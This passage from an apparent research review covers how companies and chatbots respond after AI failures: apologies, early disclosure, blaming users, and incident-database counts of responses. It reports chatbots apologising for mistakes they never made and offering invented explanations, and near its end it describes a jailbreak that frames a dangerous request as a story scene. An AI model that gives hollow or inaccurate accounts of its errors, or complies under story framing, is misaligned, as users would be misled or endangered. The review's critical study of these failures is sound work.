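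Apologies may also lose value when people hear many of them from different sources. Szanton et al. (2025) describe an earlier experiment by Okimoto and colleagues, who reminded participants how many prominent people and institutions had recently apologised. These participants were more likely to expect an apology and less likely to find it satisfying. AI companies that regularly apologise and say they have improved their safeguards could run into both problems.

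The Uber result does not prove that words are useless. Riders opened only about 30% of the emails, and the messages were thin by the standard of Lewicki and colleagues. None of them used the word "sorry", explained what had caused the delay or offered to repair it, and only one explicitly accepted fault. A late taxi is also a minor inconvenience, so a coupon for another ride is a reasonable remedy, but a coupon would insult the parents in the pharmacy case. Spending is a good measure of whether customers come back, but people injured by a product may not want to use it again, and may want an admission more than money.

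Abeler and colleagues found that apologies persuaded more customers on an auction website to change a bad rating of the seller than money did. Halperin and colleagues suggest that the payment looked like a bribe, because the seller offered it in exchange for a better rating. An AI company could arouse similar suspicion if it offered compensation on condition that the injured person kept quiet.

### Accepting blame for bad results

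Fiona Lee, Christopher Peterson and Larissa Tiedens (2004) studied how companies explained poor performance to shareholders in annual reports from 1975 to 1995. Companies that named internal, controllable and specific causes did better on the stock market the following year than companies that blamed outside events.

In Business Journal's *Companies Benefit by Accepting Blame for Poor Performance*, Fiona Lee explains that accepting blame makes a company "appear more in control". This fits Weiner's theory. Controllable causes make people angrier, but they also suggest that the company could do better next year. Shareholders care a great deal about that, while someone defamed by a chatbot may care more about the harm already done. An admission that pleases investors could therefore make the victim angrier.

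Candour may not have caused the share price gains. Managers may accept blame more readily when they know how to solve the problem, and the solution could then explain the better results. Weak managers may also blame the economy and continue to perform badly for the same reasons as before. A bad financial year also differs from an injury, because admitting fault for an injury can be evidence in a lawsuit.

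Blaming an outside cause sometimes persuades people. Emory University (2004) describes an experiment in which a company blamed an earthquake for its bad results. Participants made less harsh predictions for the company if the earthquake had struck near its stores, but the excuse could backfire if it had struck far away. Participants could judge the excuse by comparing the two locations. When an AI company blames a jailbreak, the public usually can't see the prompt or the conversation, so it may not be able to tell a plausible excuse from an implausible one.

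### Disclosing a failure before others do

These studies all concern what to say after an accusation or a disappointing result. A company that discovers its own failure can also decide whether to speak before anyone accuses it. Researchers call speaking first "stealing thunder", and use "thunder" for cases in which a journalist, regulator or other outsider breaks the news.

Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) found that a company was more credible when it disclosed a crisis itself than when others disclosed it. A plausible reason is that people expect companies to hide bad news, so a company that volunteers it seems more honest. *Why practitioners do (not) apply crisis communication theory in practice* cites this work as one basis for a standard recommendation that organisations should disclose incriminating information instead of trying to conceal it.

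Claeys and Cauberghe (2012), in *Crisis response and crisis timing strategies, two sides of the same coin*, tested whether early disclosure can replace the reputation strategies of SCCT. They varied who broke the news and whether the company added a strategy, such as an apology, to objective information about the crisis. Objective information was enough when the company broke the news itself, but the company also needed a reputation strategy when an outsider broke it. This agrees with the experiments on the base response, in which practical information helped a company more than its choice of reputation strategy did.

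Later research found that the benefit depends on the company and the audience:

- *Softening the blow* (2013) found no benefit for companies with a good reputation. Consumers reacted in the same way whether the company or someone else disclosed the bad news. Disclosure did considerably soften the reaction for other companies, apparently because it made them seem more trustworthy.
- Sang Yeal Lee (2016), in *Weathering the crisis*, found that stealing thunder worked better when participants did not notice that the company was trying to persuade them, and when they were strongly attached to the brand. It did not change how severe they thought the crisis was.
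- Zhou and Shin, in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, compared six pairs of real cases from Western and non-Western countries, and concluded that the strategy may not work in the same way, or as strongly, in every culture. Six pairs are too few to say where it fails.

Sang Yeal Lee's result about severity suggests that a company can gain from early disclosure without making people underestimate the harm, which is encouraging for the public. The result about persuasion is less encouraging for companies, because the more often they use disclosure as a public relations technique, the more likely people are to recognise it as one.

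These experiments compare a company that discloses its failure with one that someone else exposes, but a real company's failure may also never be discovered. Tay's tweets were public from the start, so Microsoft could neither conceal the failure nor be the first to disclose it. The pharmacy, however, might find the wrong dose in its chat logs before the family realises what caused the overdose. Disclosing the error first would then be better for the pharmacy's reputation than being exposed, but perhaps worse than successfully concealing it. The research gives the pharmacy a selfish reason to disclose only if it thinks the story is likely to come out, but the parents need to know what happened to their child either way.

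### Restoring trust and deserving it

The Uber experiment illustrates how a convincing apology can give people little evidence about a company's future performance. Uber randomly chose which riders would receive an email saying it was working hard on reliable arrival times. Whatever Uber was doing about its estimates, these riders had no more reason to expect a punctual trip than those who received nothing. If the email had worked, it would have restored their trust without making Uber more reliable.

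In the tax accountant study, too, researchers wrote the apologies for an imaginary candidate, whose knowledge of tax law did not change between the accusation and the apology. Participants rated her higher because they inferred that she would do better. In real life that inference is sometimes right, since people who apologise often mean it. But the words alone cannot confirm it, because anyone can copy the six components of an apology or have a chatbot draft them in seconds.

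An AI company can fully repair its reputation without changing the model, the system prompt or the filters. It can also fix everything and still not be believed, particularly after an integrity failure. People who had good reasons to stop trusting a company should trust it again only when there is evidence that those reasons no longer apply.

In the economists' model, a statement is evidence that a company has changed only if an unchanged company would find it hard or expensive to make. A coupon partly meets this condition, but it shows that the company wants to keep its customers, not that it has solved the problem. The pharmacy could offer better evidence by publishing the old and new system prompts and letting an independent pharmacist ask the chatbot the same question, with the child's weight in pounds. That test would show whether the chatbot still recommends a double dose, however the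 apology is worded.

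## Do people judge a company differently when an AI system caused the harm?

The research on apologies and early disclosure mostly concerns mistakes by people or ordinary companies. When an AI system makes the mistake, the company can also blame the system. Some people may go easier on the company because they don't expect good judgment from a program. Others may blame the company more because it chose to let a program do the job. Researchers have found both reactions, and the result depends partly on how human the system seems.

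### Leniency towards algorithms

In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Abi (2021) compared what people thought of a company after an algorithm made an error with what they thought after employees made the same error. They ran eight experiments to test their theory, one as a preliminary check, and one on what companies should promise after an error.

In one experiment, 251 adults read that Fiat Chrysler was recalling 4.8 million vehicles because of a dangerous fault in the cruise control. Some learned that employees had made the mistake, and others that a computer algorithm had. On average, participants rated the company 4.17 after the employees' mistake and 4.59 after the algorithm's, where higher is better.

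The leniency also affected how much people donated. In another experiment, 157 Americans read about an electronics retailer whose charity campaign had called Covid-19 the "Chinese Virus". They could then donate some of their $1.50 fee through the retailer. They gave about 21 cents on average if an algorithm had designed the advertisement, and about 8 cents if managers had. In a preliminary check where nothing had gone wrong, an investment company that used algorithms was no more popular than one that used employees. This suggests that people were reacting to the error and not to algorithms in general.

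Srinivasan and Abi explain the leniency by how much of a mind people see in whatever made the error. They focus on agency, the capacity to intend and to act. People see less agency in an algorithm than in an employee, so they hold the algorithm less responsible and judge the company less harshly. In the Fiat Chrysler experiment, participants rated the algorithm lower than the employees on both agency (3.65 against 4.87) and responsibility (4.53 against 5.11).

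The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the leniency itself. If people hold an algorithm less responsible, they could just as easily blame the company that chose to use it. Participants rated only how responsible the source of the error was, so the study could not show where the rest of the blame went. In the published figures, participants who saw more agency in the source also tended to rate the company higher, even after accounting for how responsible they held the source. The theory did not predict this effect, which was almost three times as large as the effect of agency through responsibility, which lowered ratings.

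### When the leniency disappears

In four further experiments, Srinivasan and Abi changed the algorithm or its task. The table shows the average ratings of the company.

| What went wrong | Version | Rating after an algorithm's error | Rating after a human error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An investment company lost customers' money | Ordinary algorithm | 4.25 | 3.63 |
| | Algorithm called Charles | 3.74 | 3.63 |
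| Twitter showed users offensive tweets | Ordinary algorithm | 4.76 | 4.20 |
| | Algorithm that learns from past data | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| A fashion retailer's stylists sold people unsuitable clothes | Stylist chose alone | 3.82 | 3.37 |
| | Stylist and customer chose together | 3.41 | 3.48 |
| A university wrongly rejected Asian American applicants | Error in test scores | 4.46 | 3.99 |
| | Error in judging personality | 3.76 | 4.28 |

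Participants no longer judged a company less harshly for an algorithm's error than for a human one when the algorithm had a man's name, or when they were told that it learned from data or worked with the customer. When the task was to judge university applicants' personalities, participants thought worse of the university for an algorithm's error than for a human one.

Srinivasan and Abi argue that each of these changes makes an algorithm seem more human. That fits the cases where the two ratings became nearly equal, but it does not explain why the university did worse with an algorithm than with employees. A simpler explanation is that people doubt algorithms can judge personality, as earlier research had found, and blame the university for using one.

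The experiments appeared before ChatGPT, and none involved a general-purpose chatbot. But today's chatbots often have all the features that removed the leniency. They learn from data and hold conversations, some have human names such as Claude, and people ask them for personal judgements. If the results carry over, AI developers can expect little sympathy on the grounds that a machine made the mistake. However, the experiments changed one feature at a time, so they don't show what happens when a system has all of them.

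The Twitter result also suggests that a company's wording affects how harshly people judge it. Twitter's system did the same thing in both versions, but people were more forgiving when they read about "algorithms" than when they read that the algorithms learned from past data. People could therefore be more lenient toward a company that attributes a harmful output to "an automated system" than toward one that gives a more informative description.

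In their last experiment, Srinivasan and Abi told 368 adults about the Fiat Chrysler recall and said that the company would increase either human or technological supervision. After an algorithm's error, the company's rating was 4.13 if it promised human supervision and 4.71 if it promised technological supervision. After an employee's error, the rating was slightly higher if it promised human supervision. Srinivasan and Abi conclude that companies should not publicise human supervision after an algorithm's error. Facebook did so in 2017, when its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised more human review after an algorithm let anti-Semitic advertisements appear.

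This is advice about reputation, and it could be bad for customers. If the online pharmacy in the earlier example now has a pharmacist check every dose, parents need to know that, and other pharmacies may want to copy it.

### Blaming the public

Microsoft first responded to Tay's tweets by pointing to users who had abused the bot. Prahl and Goh (2021) reviewed 23 AI failures, along with the companies' responses and the media coverage. They concluded that several familiar response strategies can work after an AI failure, while others tend not to. They also identified a newer strategy, mirroring, in which the company denies responsibility and attributes the failure to the public's misuse of the technology. This strategy takes advantage of uncertainty about who is accountable for AI.

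Under SCCT, mirroring is a form of denial. It is harder to dispute than most denials because people outside the company usually can't see the user's prompt, the system prompt or the filters.

A review of 23 cases can show that companies use mirroring, but the cases differ in too many other ways to show whether it works. *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures* (Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the European Marketing Academy's annual conference, reports two studies that tested mirroring. In the first, 58 American consumers read a news report about a company's faulty chatbot. The report gave four arguments about who might be responsible, one each for the company, its customers, the developer and the chatbot itself. The readers disagreed about who was to blame, and mirroring depends on this kind of uncertainty.

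In the second study, 586 Americans read about a chatbot failure at an invented airline. This time the news story had four versions, which blamed either the airline, its customers, the developer or the chatbot. The airline then blamed its customers, with or without expressing empathy for them. Participants rated the airline's reputation from 1 to 7.

| Who the news story blamed | Airline blamed customers without empathy | Airline blamed customers with empathy |
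|---|---|---|
| Customers | 3.96 | 4.28 |
| The airline, the chatbot or the developer | 3.46 | 4.29 |

In an experiment by Jimenez Barreto and colleagues, mirroring worked better with empathy than without it. They conclude that mirroring with empathy can significantly reduce the damage to a company's reputation, whoever the media blame, but this goes further than their results support. The airline blamed its customers in every version, and the experiment did not test an apology, a plain account of the facts or silence, so it does not show whether mirroring works better than other responses.

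The results are still worrying for customers. When the airline blamed its customers without showing empathy, readers thought worse of it if the news story had blamed someone else. This is reasonable, because the airline was contradicting the reporting. The difference disappeared when the airline added a few sympathetic words. If this also happens outside experiments, a company can blame its customers against the evidence without further damage to its reputation, as long as it expresses sympathy.

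### Denial, excuse and apology after an AI failure

Choi's 2024 doctoral dissertation at Colorado State University, *The Role of Ethics of Care Messaging in AI Crisis Communication*, did include an apology. Choi excluded people who failed attention checks, leaving 532 participants. They first read a profile of an invented company, Hexxa, and rated it. They then learned that its AI recruiting tool favoured men, and read one of three responses. Hexxa either denied ever using the tool to evaluate candidates, made the excuse that it had not meant to discriminate, or admitted the problem and promised to find a solution.

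Choi also varied how much care the company expressed. Some responses expressed none, and others contained general remarks about understanding people's feelings and valuing relationships. The most caring ones expressed deep concern, put doing right by the victims ahead of legal obligations, and included plans to prevent a repeat. The table shows how participants then rated Hexxa's reputation on a scale from 1 to 7.

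| Response | No care expressed | Some care | A great deal of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 3.81 | 3.94 | 3.78 |
| Excuse | 3.66 | 4.36 | 4.44 |
| Apology | 4.28 | 4.82 | 5.93 |

Overall, apology clearly did better than denial or excuse, which did not differ significantly from each other. But when the company expressed no care, apology did not do significantly better than denial. Caring language made an apology much more effective but did not help a denial.

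The most caring responses in Choi's study also contained a plan of action, so the results cannot show whether readers responded to the warm tone or to the plan. People who want to prevent more discrimination should care mainly about the plan.

Choi also tested whether a response improved Hexxa's reputation directly, or only by improving people's sense of their relationship with the company, which includes trust, satisfaction and commitment. Once the analysis took this relationship into account, the type of response had no significant direct effect on reputation or on people's intention to support the company.

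Choi takes this as evidence that a response works through the relationship. That may be right, but the measures of relationship and reputation overlap, as the ratings did in Page's experiment. One relationship question was whether Hexxa could be relied on to keep its promises, and one reputation question was whether participants trusted it to make good decisions for customers.

Most surprisingly, Hexxa's reputation was better after the apology than before the scandal. Among participants who read an apology, its average rating rose from 4.02 to 5.02. These people had known Hexxa for only a few minutes, and its tool had not rejected any of them for a job. A study of a real company with a long record, or of women whose applications it had rejected, would be a much harder test of the apology.

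Myroniuk's master's thesis, *Crisis Communication of Big Tech Firms During AI-Related Ethical Scandals* (2026), used real companies instead. Myroniuk randomly assigned 389 respondents in Europe to read about one of three responses and rate it from 1 to 5. Amazon had blamed customers and researchers after its facial recognition software wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress to mugshots. Google had let a contract for military AI expire and published ethical principles. OpenAI had replaced most of its board after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned five days later. Amazon's response scored 2.02 for trustworthiness, Google's 3.24 and OpenAI's 3.79.

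Amazon's low score fits Choi's finding that denial does badly, but it is weak evidence because the three cases differ in several ways. Only Amazon's involved a harmful output, and the companies also differed in how they responded and what people already thought of them.

Myroniuk puts more weight on the finding that OpenAI's response also scored highest for "ethics-washing", which means using ethical language mainly to protect an image. Myroniuk concludes that people can find a statement both credible and self-serving. This is plausible, but Myroniuk labels the ethics-washing scale "reverse-coded" and then treats high scores as a sign of more suspicion. If high scores actually mean less suspicion, the two results don't conflict, and respondents simply trusted OpenAI's response most. It is unclear from the thesis which reading is correct.

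### Forgiving the company and still wanting rules

*Attributional Ambiguity in AI-Mediated Harm* (2026), a study from Hong Kong Baptist University, concludes that after an AI system causes harm, people want both to repair their relationship with the company and to have the government control the technology. The study surveyed 705 people about harms such as discrimination by AI. It examined how their views of the company's responsibility related to anger and empathy, and how these emotions related to forgiving the company and demanding regulation.

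A survey of this kind can show that attitudes are correlated, but not that one causes another. People may judge a company negligent because they are angry, or the judgment may be what made them angry. Even so, willingness to forgive a company and support for regulation are clearly different attitudes. The parents in the pharmacy case, for example, could accept a sincere apology and still think that no chatbot should recommend doses for children without a pharmacist's approval. A company that measures only its own reputation would not detect that support for regulation.

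### Dividing responsibility between several companies

Most of these experiments involve a single company, but a harmful output can involve a developer, a deployer and a user. *When the Algorithm Becomes the Brand Crisis* (Torkestani and Mansouri, September 2026) proposes a theory for such cases, based on existing research and documents rather than a new experiment.

According to the theory, people first work out what each party contributed, which depends on the details of the incident. They then judge each party's ability, integrity and fairness, and what the incident means for their relationship with it. In the pharmacy case, people might doubt the developer's skill because the model did not flag an implausible weight, and the pharmacy's integrity because it told the chatbot to ask no questions. An incident can become a crisis for an organisation. The crisis can then become a scandal if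 the public comes to see it as a moral matter, though Torkestani and Mansouri stress that this does not always happen.

Torkestani and Mansouri also argue that the conflicting findings can both be correct, because people assign responsibility differently for different incidents. An algorithm's involvement protects a company in some settings, as Srinivasan and Abi found, but in others people hold the company responsible for what its robot or chatbot did. This explanation is sensible, but a theory that fits opposite results is useful only if it can predict which one will occur. Srinivasan and Abi's experiments offer a start, since they identify features, such as a human name, that researchers could test on real chatbots.

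Torkestani and Mansouri recommend what they call accountable transparency, which has six parts:

- prompt notice of the incident
- an account that people can understand
- an acknowledgement of what the organisation was responsible for in its particular role
- a remedy
- evidence that it has corrected the problem
- recourse, meaning a way to challenge the outcome

Four of the six parts closely match the questions about what happened, the company's own decisions, help for those harmed, and changes that outsiders can check. The other two, prompt notice and recourse, are useful additions. The parents need the warning before they give another dose, and they need somewhere to go if they think the pharmacy's account is wrong. Nobody has yet tested the six parts together. Torkestani and Mansouri say the evidence is stronger on immediate reactions, such as blame and trust, than on lasting reputation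 or sales.

An AI failure can also hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. Wang and Laufer (2025) argue in *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI* that this is most likely when companies seem similar and the failure looks typical of the whole group. The risk is especially high with generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, because people tend to think such systems are much the same. For example, when the magazine Sports Illustrated published AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, other media companies that used AI also came under suspicion.

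Wang and Laufer advise a company in this position to emphasise that a technical failure is unique to the other firm, and to describe how its own technology differs. That is reasonable if the claims are true, but many companies build products on the same few models, so a second pharmacy might be using the model that recommended the double dose. It should check whether its own chatbot makes the same mistake before telling customers that the problem is limited to the other firm.

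### Does a chatbot's own apology count?

Suppose the parent returns to the pharmacy's chatbot and tells it that the child is now in hospital. The chatbot will probably apologise immediately and at some length. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes a real case in which a user told Microsoft's Copilot that an earlier wrong answer had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, understood how frustrating this could be and wanted to help make things right.

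Magnus and colleagues, who are philosophers, argue that such replies from chatbots are not real apologies. They begin with Nick Smith's account of the most serious kind of apology, which has twelve typical features, including that the person apologising acknowledges the facts, accepts responsibility, is actually to blame, feels sorrow or guilt, and promises not to do it again. A recorded message that apologises for keeping callers on hold has almost none of these features. A chatbot's reply is longer and fits the situation better, but no feeling lies behind its sympathetic words. However, Smith's list describes an ideal that many ordinary apologies also fail to meet, so failing to meet it does not prove that chatbots cannot apologise.

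Magnus and colleagues' stronger argument is that apologising is an action. When an umpire calls a player out, the call changes the player's position in the game only because the umpire has the authority to make it. Similarly, an apology requires someone who can take a stand on their own conduct. A chatbot uses the word "I" because the text it learned from is full of it, and Magnus and colleagues see no reason to think that it has beliefs about itself as the wrongdoer. Some philosophers think that language models may have something like beliefs. Magnus and colleagues doubt this, and add that being able to make a statement would still not be enough for an apology.

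One possible reply is that users can treat a chatbot's apology as a useful pretence, just as people find their way around the night sky by Orion's belt although no hunter is up there. Magnus and colleagues accept that this may work for a chatbot's factual statements, which can direct a user to something real. However, pretending that a chatbot is sorry only lets the user imagine things about the chatbot.

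A chatbot's apology is poor evidence of change, whether or not chatbots can have beliefs. The AI Weirdness blog post *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes ChatGPT apologising, in a new conversation, for a recommendation about hiring a giraffe that it had never made. The economists who studied Uber argued that an apology conveys nothing if good and bad companies can make it equally easily. A chatbot's apology is an extreme case, because the chatbot will produce one even when it has made no mistake.

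Users may still prefer some of these apologies to others. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, tested this in a preregistered study, which means that they published their plan before collecting the data. Of all the experiments on AI failures described here, it comes closest to the chatbots people now use, and most of its 162 participants knew ChatGPT. They read conversations in which a chatbot got the time of a booking wrong, invented a reference to a research article, or suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked solving problems. For each mistake, they chose between pairs of apologies:

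- A rote apology contained only the words "I'm sorry".
- An explanatory apology added a cause, such as bias in the training data.
- An empathic apology added an acknowledgement of how the mistake might affect the user.

Participants generally preferred explanations, but they favoured empathy for the biased career advice and had no clear preference for the invented reference. They were more willing to trust a chatbot's next answer after the wrong booking time than after the biased advice or the invented reference.

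These were minor mistakes, and the chatbot corrected each one immediately. Every correction participants saw came with an apology, so the study cannot show that apologising helped. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves. A real chatbot can produce an explanation that sounds just as good without any record of what went wrong. In the pharmacy case, it might tell the parent that it sometimes makes mistakes because of patterns in its training data. That explanation would be true of almost any error, and it leaves out the instruction to ask no questions.

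When Ashktorab and colleagues asked participants how responsible chatbots are for what they do, about 31% of the explanations pointed to the people who make or use them. One participant wrote, "The humans behind the AI are responsible."

A chatbot could still deliver an apology on a company's behalf, just as a letter can. The pharmacy's staff would first have to learn of the parent's complaint, find out what happened, decide what they were responsible for and approve the message. If the chatbot apologises on its own and nobody at the pharmacy reads the conversation, the parent may believe the pharmacy has accepted responsibility when no one there has heard about the child.

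## How do developers usually respond to reported harm?

Researchers have also studied what companies say and do after real AI incidents, using public databases that volunteers and editors compile mainly from news reports. Two large studies from 2025 found that companies often comment on an incident, but much less often pay compensation, redesign the product or withdraw it. Companies almost never publish a full explanation on their own initiative.

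### Statements, remedies and reforms

Xiao and colleagues studied the AIAAIC repository, an independent collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. In 671 of the 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024, someone had taken concrete action, such as refunding customers or changing a policy. The researchers read 200 of these closely, identified ten kinds of response and sorted them by four goals: acknowledgment, attribution, remedy and reform. Remedy includes penalties for those responsible as well as compensation for the people harmed, and reform includes changes to laws as well as to products.

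The table shows how often each response occurred. The last column counts only companies that develop, deploy or sell the AI system, since regulators, journalists and victims also respond to incidents.

| Goal | Response | Incidents where anyone did this | Incidents where an AI company did this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Public outcry | 9% | 0% |
| | Statement by the responsible party | 51% | 46% |
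| Attribution | Investigation | 34% | 7% |
| | Lawsuit | 17% | 1% |
| Remedy | Fine, dismissal or other penalty | 11% | 1% |
| | Compensation | 6% | 5% |
| Reform | Design change | 11% | 10% |
| | Removal of content or product recall | 11% | 9% |
| | Discontinuation of a product or feature | 4% | 4% |
| | Change of law or policy | 7% | 3% |

Companies made statements more than four times as often as they took any other step, but a statement is not necessarily an admission of fault. Air Canada acknowledged that its chatbot had misinformed a customer and promised to update the chatbot. Tesla, facing a lawsuit over a crash, released vehicle logs that suggested the driver was at fault. Both count as statements, so the 51% figure doesn't show how often companies accepted responsibility.

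Companies did not always pay compensation voluntarily. DoorDash paid $2.5 million to settle a class action over misleading tipping practices, and a Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 for harm caused by its autocomplete suggestions. Companies had almost complete control over design changes, however, and usually made them without outside oversight.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that companies are more likely to manage perceptions than to fix the problem. The figures fit this, but part of the gap may only reflect timing. A company can issue a statement within an hour, while a redesign may take months, and by then reporters may have lost interest.

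The figures are also approximate because a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, did most of the coding. It read the summary and linked articles for each incident, listed who had done what, and decided which of the ten responses had occurred. The researchers checked its work on 20 incidents per response, half with the response and half without. The model was right 87% of the time about whether a response had occurred and 79% of the time about who was behind it. For compensation and design changes, it made four mistakes in 20. Such errors could considerably change a figure as small as 6%, but they are unlikely to explain the difference between 6% and 51%.

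### Almost no official explanations

The AI Incident Database began collecting companies' own accounts of incidents in December 2022. *Introducing AI Incident Responses* (Schwartz, 2022) describes this as a practice from the security industry, where people involved in an attack use a structured response to learn from it and help others protect themselves.

The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident Response”* defines a response as a public, official statement from an organisation or individual allegedly responsible for the system. The statement should typically explain the incident, what they are doing to remedy it, and how they will prevent another. The list in Richards and colleagues' paper leaves out the remedy. The definition does not specifically call for compensation.

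Richards and colleagues downloaded the database on 10 March 2025, when it contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them. Editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, covering only 48 incidents. The researchers read these 163 reports and found that 97% did not meet the database's own definition of a response.

Many reports tagged as responses described what people other than the developers had done. In one case, someone circulated AI-generated nude images of girls at a New Jersey high school. Editors tagged 21 reports about it as responses. Those reports covered the actions of parents, the school, the police and legislators, but the database listed no known developer or deployer for the incident.

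Other reports quoted a company's reply to a journalist or regulator. Richards and colleagues write that these replies "often involved blaming a third party or the user", a judgement based on reading the replies, not counting them. The publisher of Sports Illustrated said that an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote the suspect articles. Another company sold hospitals an algorithm for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The algorithm made far more errors than advertised, and the company's spokesperson pointed out that customers could tailor it to their own practice. Both replies may be accurate, but they direct attention to someone else's decisions and leave open what the publisher did to check the articles and what the software company did to check its product in real hospitals.

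Only five reports were official responses. The paper gives five of 64 in one place and five of 163 in another, and only the second matches the 97%. The five include Microsoft's post about Tay and Google's statement about its Gemini chatbot, which had generated images of racially diverse Nazis. Google acknowledged inaccuracies in historical images and said it was working on a fix, but did not apologise.

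Knightscope, a maker of security robots, published another of the five after one of its robots collided with a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in 2016. The database uses this report as an example of a response because Knightscope gave its view of what happened and why, apologised, and described how it would make amends. The company also wrote that its robots had driven over 25,000 miles without any reported incidents. Benoit would call this reducing offensiveness, because it reminds readers of the company's good record. According to the database, Knightscope gave few details about preventing another collision, which is what other robot makers most need to know.

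Xiao and colleagues counted any statement that appeared in an incident's summary or linked articles, and found statements after half of all incidents. Richards and colleagues looked for explanations that companies had published themselves, and found only five official responses. Both results can be true if companies usually wait for someone to ask before commenting.

### Who gets a fuller response

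Richards and colleagues found that tagged responses were more common for incidents with no known developer or deployer, which made up 9% of all incidents but 29% of those with responses. Incidents where the same organisation was both developer and deployer made up 45% of the total but only 33% of those with responses. This doesn't show that known companies are less willing to answer, because most of the tagged reports were about other people's reactions. The public may be angrier when there is nobody to hold responsible.

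The researchers also found no responses from large technology companies to incidents in which another business had deployed their language model. This gap matters in the pharmacy case because, although the pharmacy can explain its system prompt, only the developer can explain why the model did not flag an implausible weight.

Richards and colleagues report what they call tentative evidence that, when no law compels a company to act, organisations get more substantive responses than individual users. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay abused people on Twitter, but opened an official investigation within a month when it harmed an organisation. The difference is plausible because organisations often have lawyers and business relationships that individuals lack. But the comparison rests on very few cases, which differ in more than the kind of victim.

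### Newer counts from 2026

Researchers published more counts in 2026, but none directly updates the earlier figures. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 9,705 news articles for actions taken in response to AI incidents. They found such actions in 6,893 articles, about 71%. This is not the share of incidents that companies responded to, because several articles can cover one incident and the actions include court rulings and new regulations.

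Some of the actions are only promises. From an article about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, the model extracted the removal of more than 50 channels, which a reader can check, but also YouTube's assurance that thousands of people would be flagging content around the clock, for which a reader has only the company's word.

Popchanovska and colleagues started from an existing list of ways to reduce AI risks and had to add a category called "Avoidance & Denial" for companies that reject responsibility, dispute that any harm occurred, or repeat that they followed the law. The researchers describe this as a way of limiting liability rather than reducing harm.

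Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2020 to 2026. They found some form of recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of them, compared with the 4% of incidents in which Xiao and colleagues found that a product or feature had been discontinued. This does not mean that companies have become much more willing to withdraw products:

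- Mumtaz and colleagues included temporary suspensions and recalls as well as permanent withdrawals.
- They excluded scams, impersonation and misinformation, where there is often no faulty product to withdraw.
- They identified withdrawals partly by searching for words such as "recall" and "shutdown", which may also appear when someone is only demanding one.

Even in this sample, companies typically acted only after the harm had occurred and outsiders had put pressure on them.

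Mumtaz and colleagues also found that outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers discovered 95% of the problems, while internal monitoring discovered only 24 of the 480. In most recorded incidents, then, the company had little chance to steal thunder by disclosing the problem first. However, problems that a company finds and fixes quietly are unlikely to appear in the database, so internal monitoring probably finds a larger share of all problems than of recorded ones.

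The most recent study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), compared companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission against 1,901 AI incidents recorded up to September 2026. Registered companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and may be liable for misleading statements. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%, in their filings. In half of the cases, the company mentioned that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing.

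Companies have become better at general warnings. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that companies did not mention fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies can warn about a risk without acknowledging that it has already led to an incident, as Meta did when it added AI agents to the risks in its filings.

The 1.7% is not comparable with the 51% for public statements, because a company can apologise publicly for an incident and still consider it too small to matter to shareholders. The study also excludes private companies, such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet, Google's parent.

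### What incident databases miss

All these studies depend on what reaches the databases. Richards and colleagues warn that the press favours surprising or controversial incidents, and that the AI Incident Database relies almost entirely on reports in English. A few people submit many of the reports. One submitter said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. The databases could easily miss a careful explanation that a company publishes months later.

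*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that so much harm goes unreported that a database probably gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm, even if it counts some incidents twice. The same reasoning does not work for response rates, because nobody knows whether companies respond more or less often to incidents that the press ignores. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes a similar limit in aviation, the model for the AI Incident Database, where NASA warns against using reports from its voluntary system to estimate how often incidents occur or whether they are increasing.

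Private responses are mostly invisible. If the pharmacy paid the family's costs and corrected its system prompt without announcing it, a database would show no response. It would also show none if the pharmacy emailed the parents to blame them for the typing error. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, found that a few participants had tried to report harmful experiences to the companies and met with deflection, blame or silence. A handful of interviews cannot show how common this is, but the researchers could hear about these complaints even if they never made the news.

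Many harmful outputs never qualify for an incident database. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to look for signs of harm or near harm, such as someone relying on a chatbot's answer. A false or offensive answer is not enough by itself. If the parent had ignored the recommended dose, editors would probably have left the case out, even though the next parent might follow the same advice.

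The guide, published in October 2026, also defines a response as any concrete action taken because of an incident, including a lawsuit or a new regulation. The number of recorded responses may therefore rise even if companies explain no more than before.

The two 2025 studies provide little evidence about chatbots in particular. Their data include Tesla crashes, police use of facial recognition, social media feeds and scams with faked videos. One dataset ends in December 2024 and the other in March 2025, so neither includes more recent incidents involving AI agents. The developers of today's chatbots and agents may respond more or less often than the companies in these studies.

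## Is it fair to blame the user or the prompt?

Companies that blame the user for an AI incident are sometimes right. Some people deliberately try to make a chatbot produce something terrible, and the public should know when that happens.

### When the explanation is accurate

Hyrum Anderson, who co-wrote a book on attacks against machine learning, describes a common jailbreak in *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024). A chatbot will probably refuse a dangerous request made directly, but it may comply if the user presents it as a scene in a story. Researchers have fooled a variety of chatbots with such attacks.

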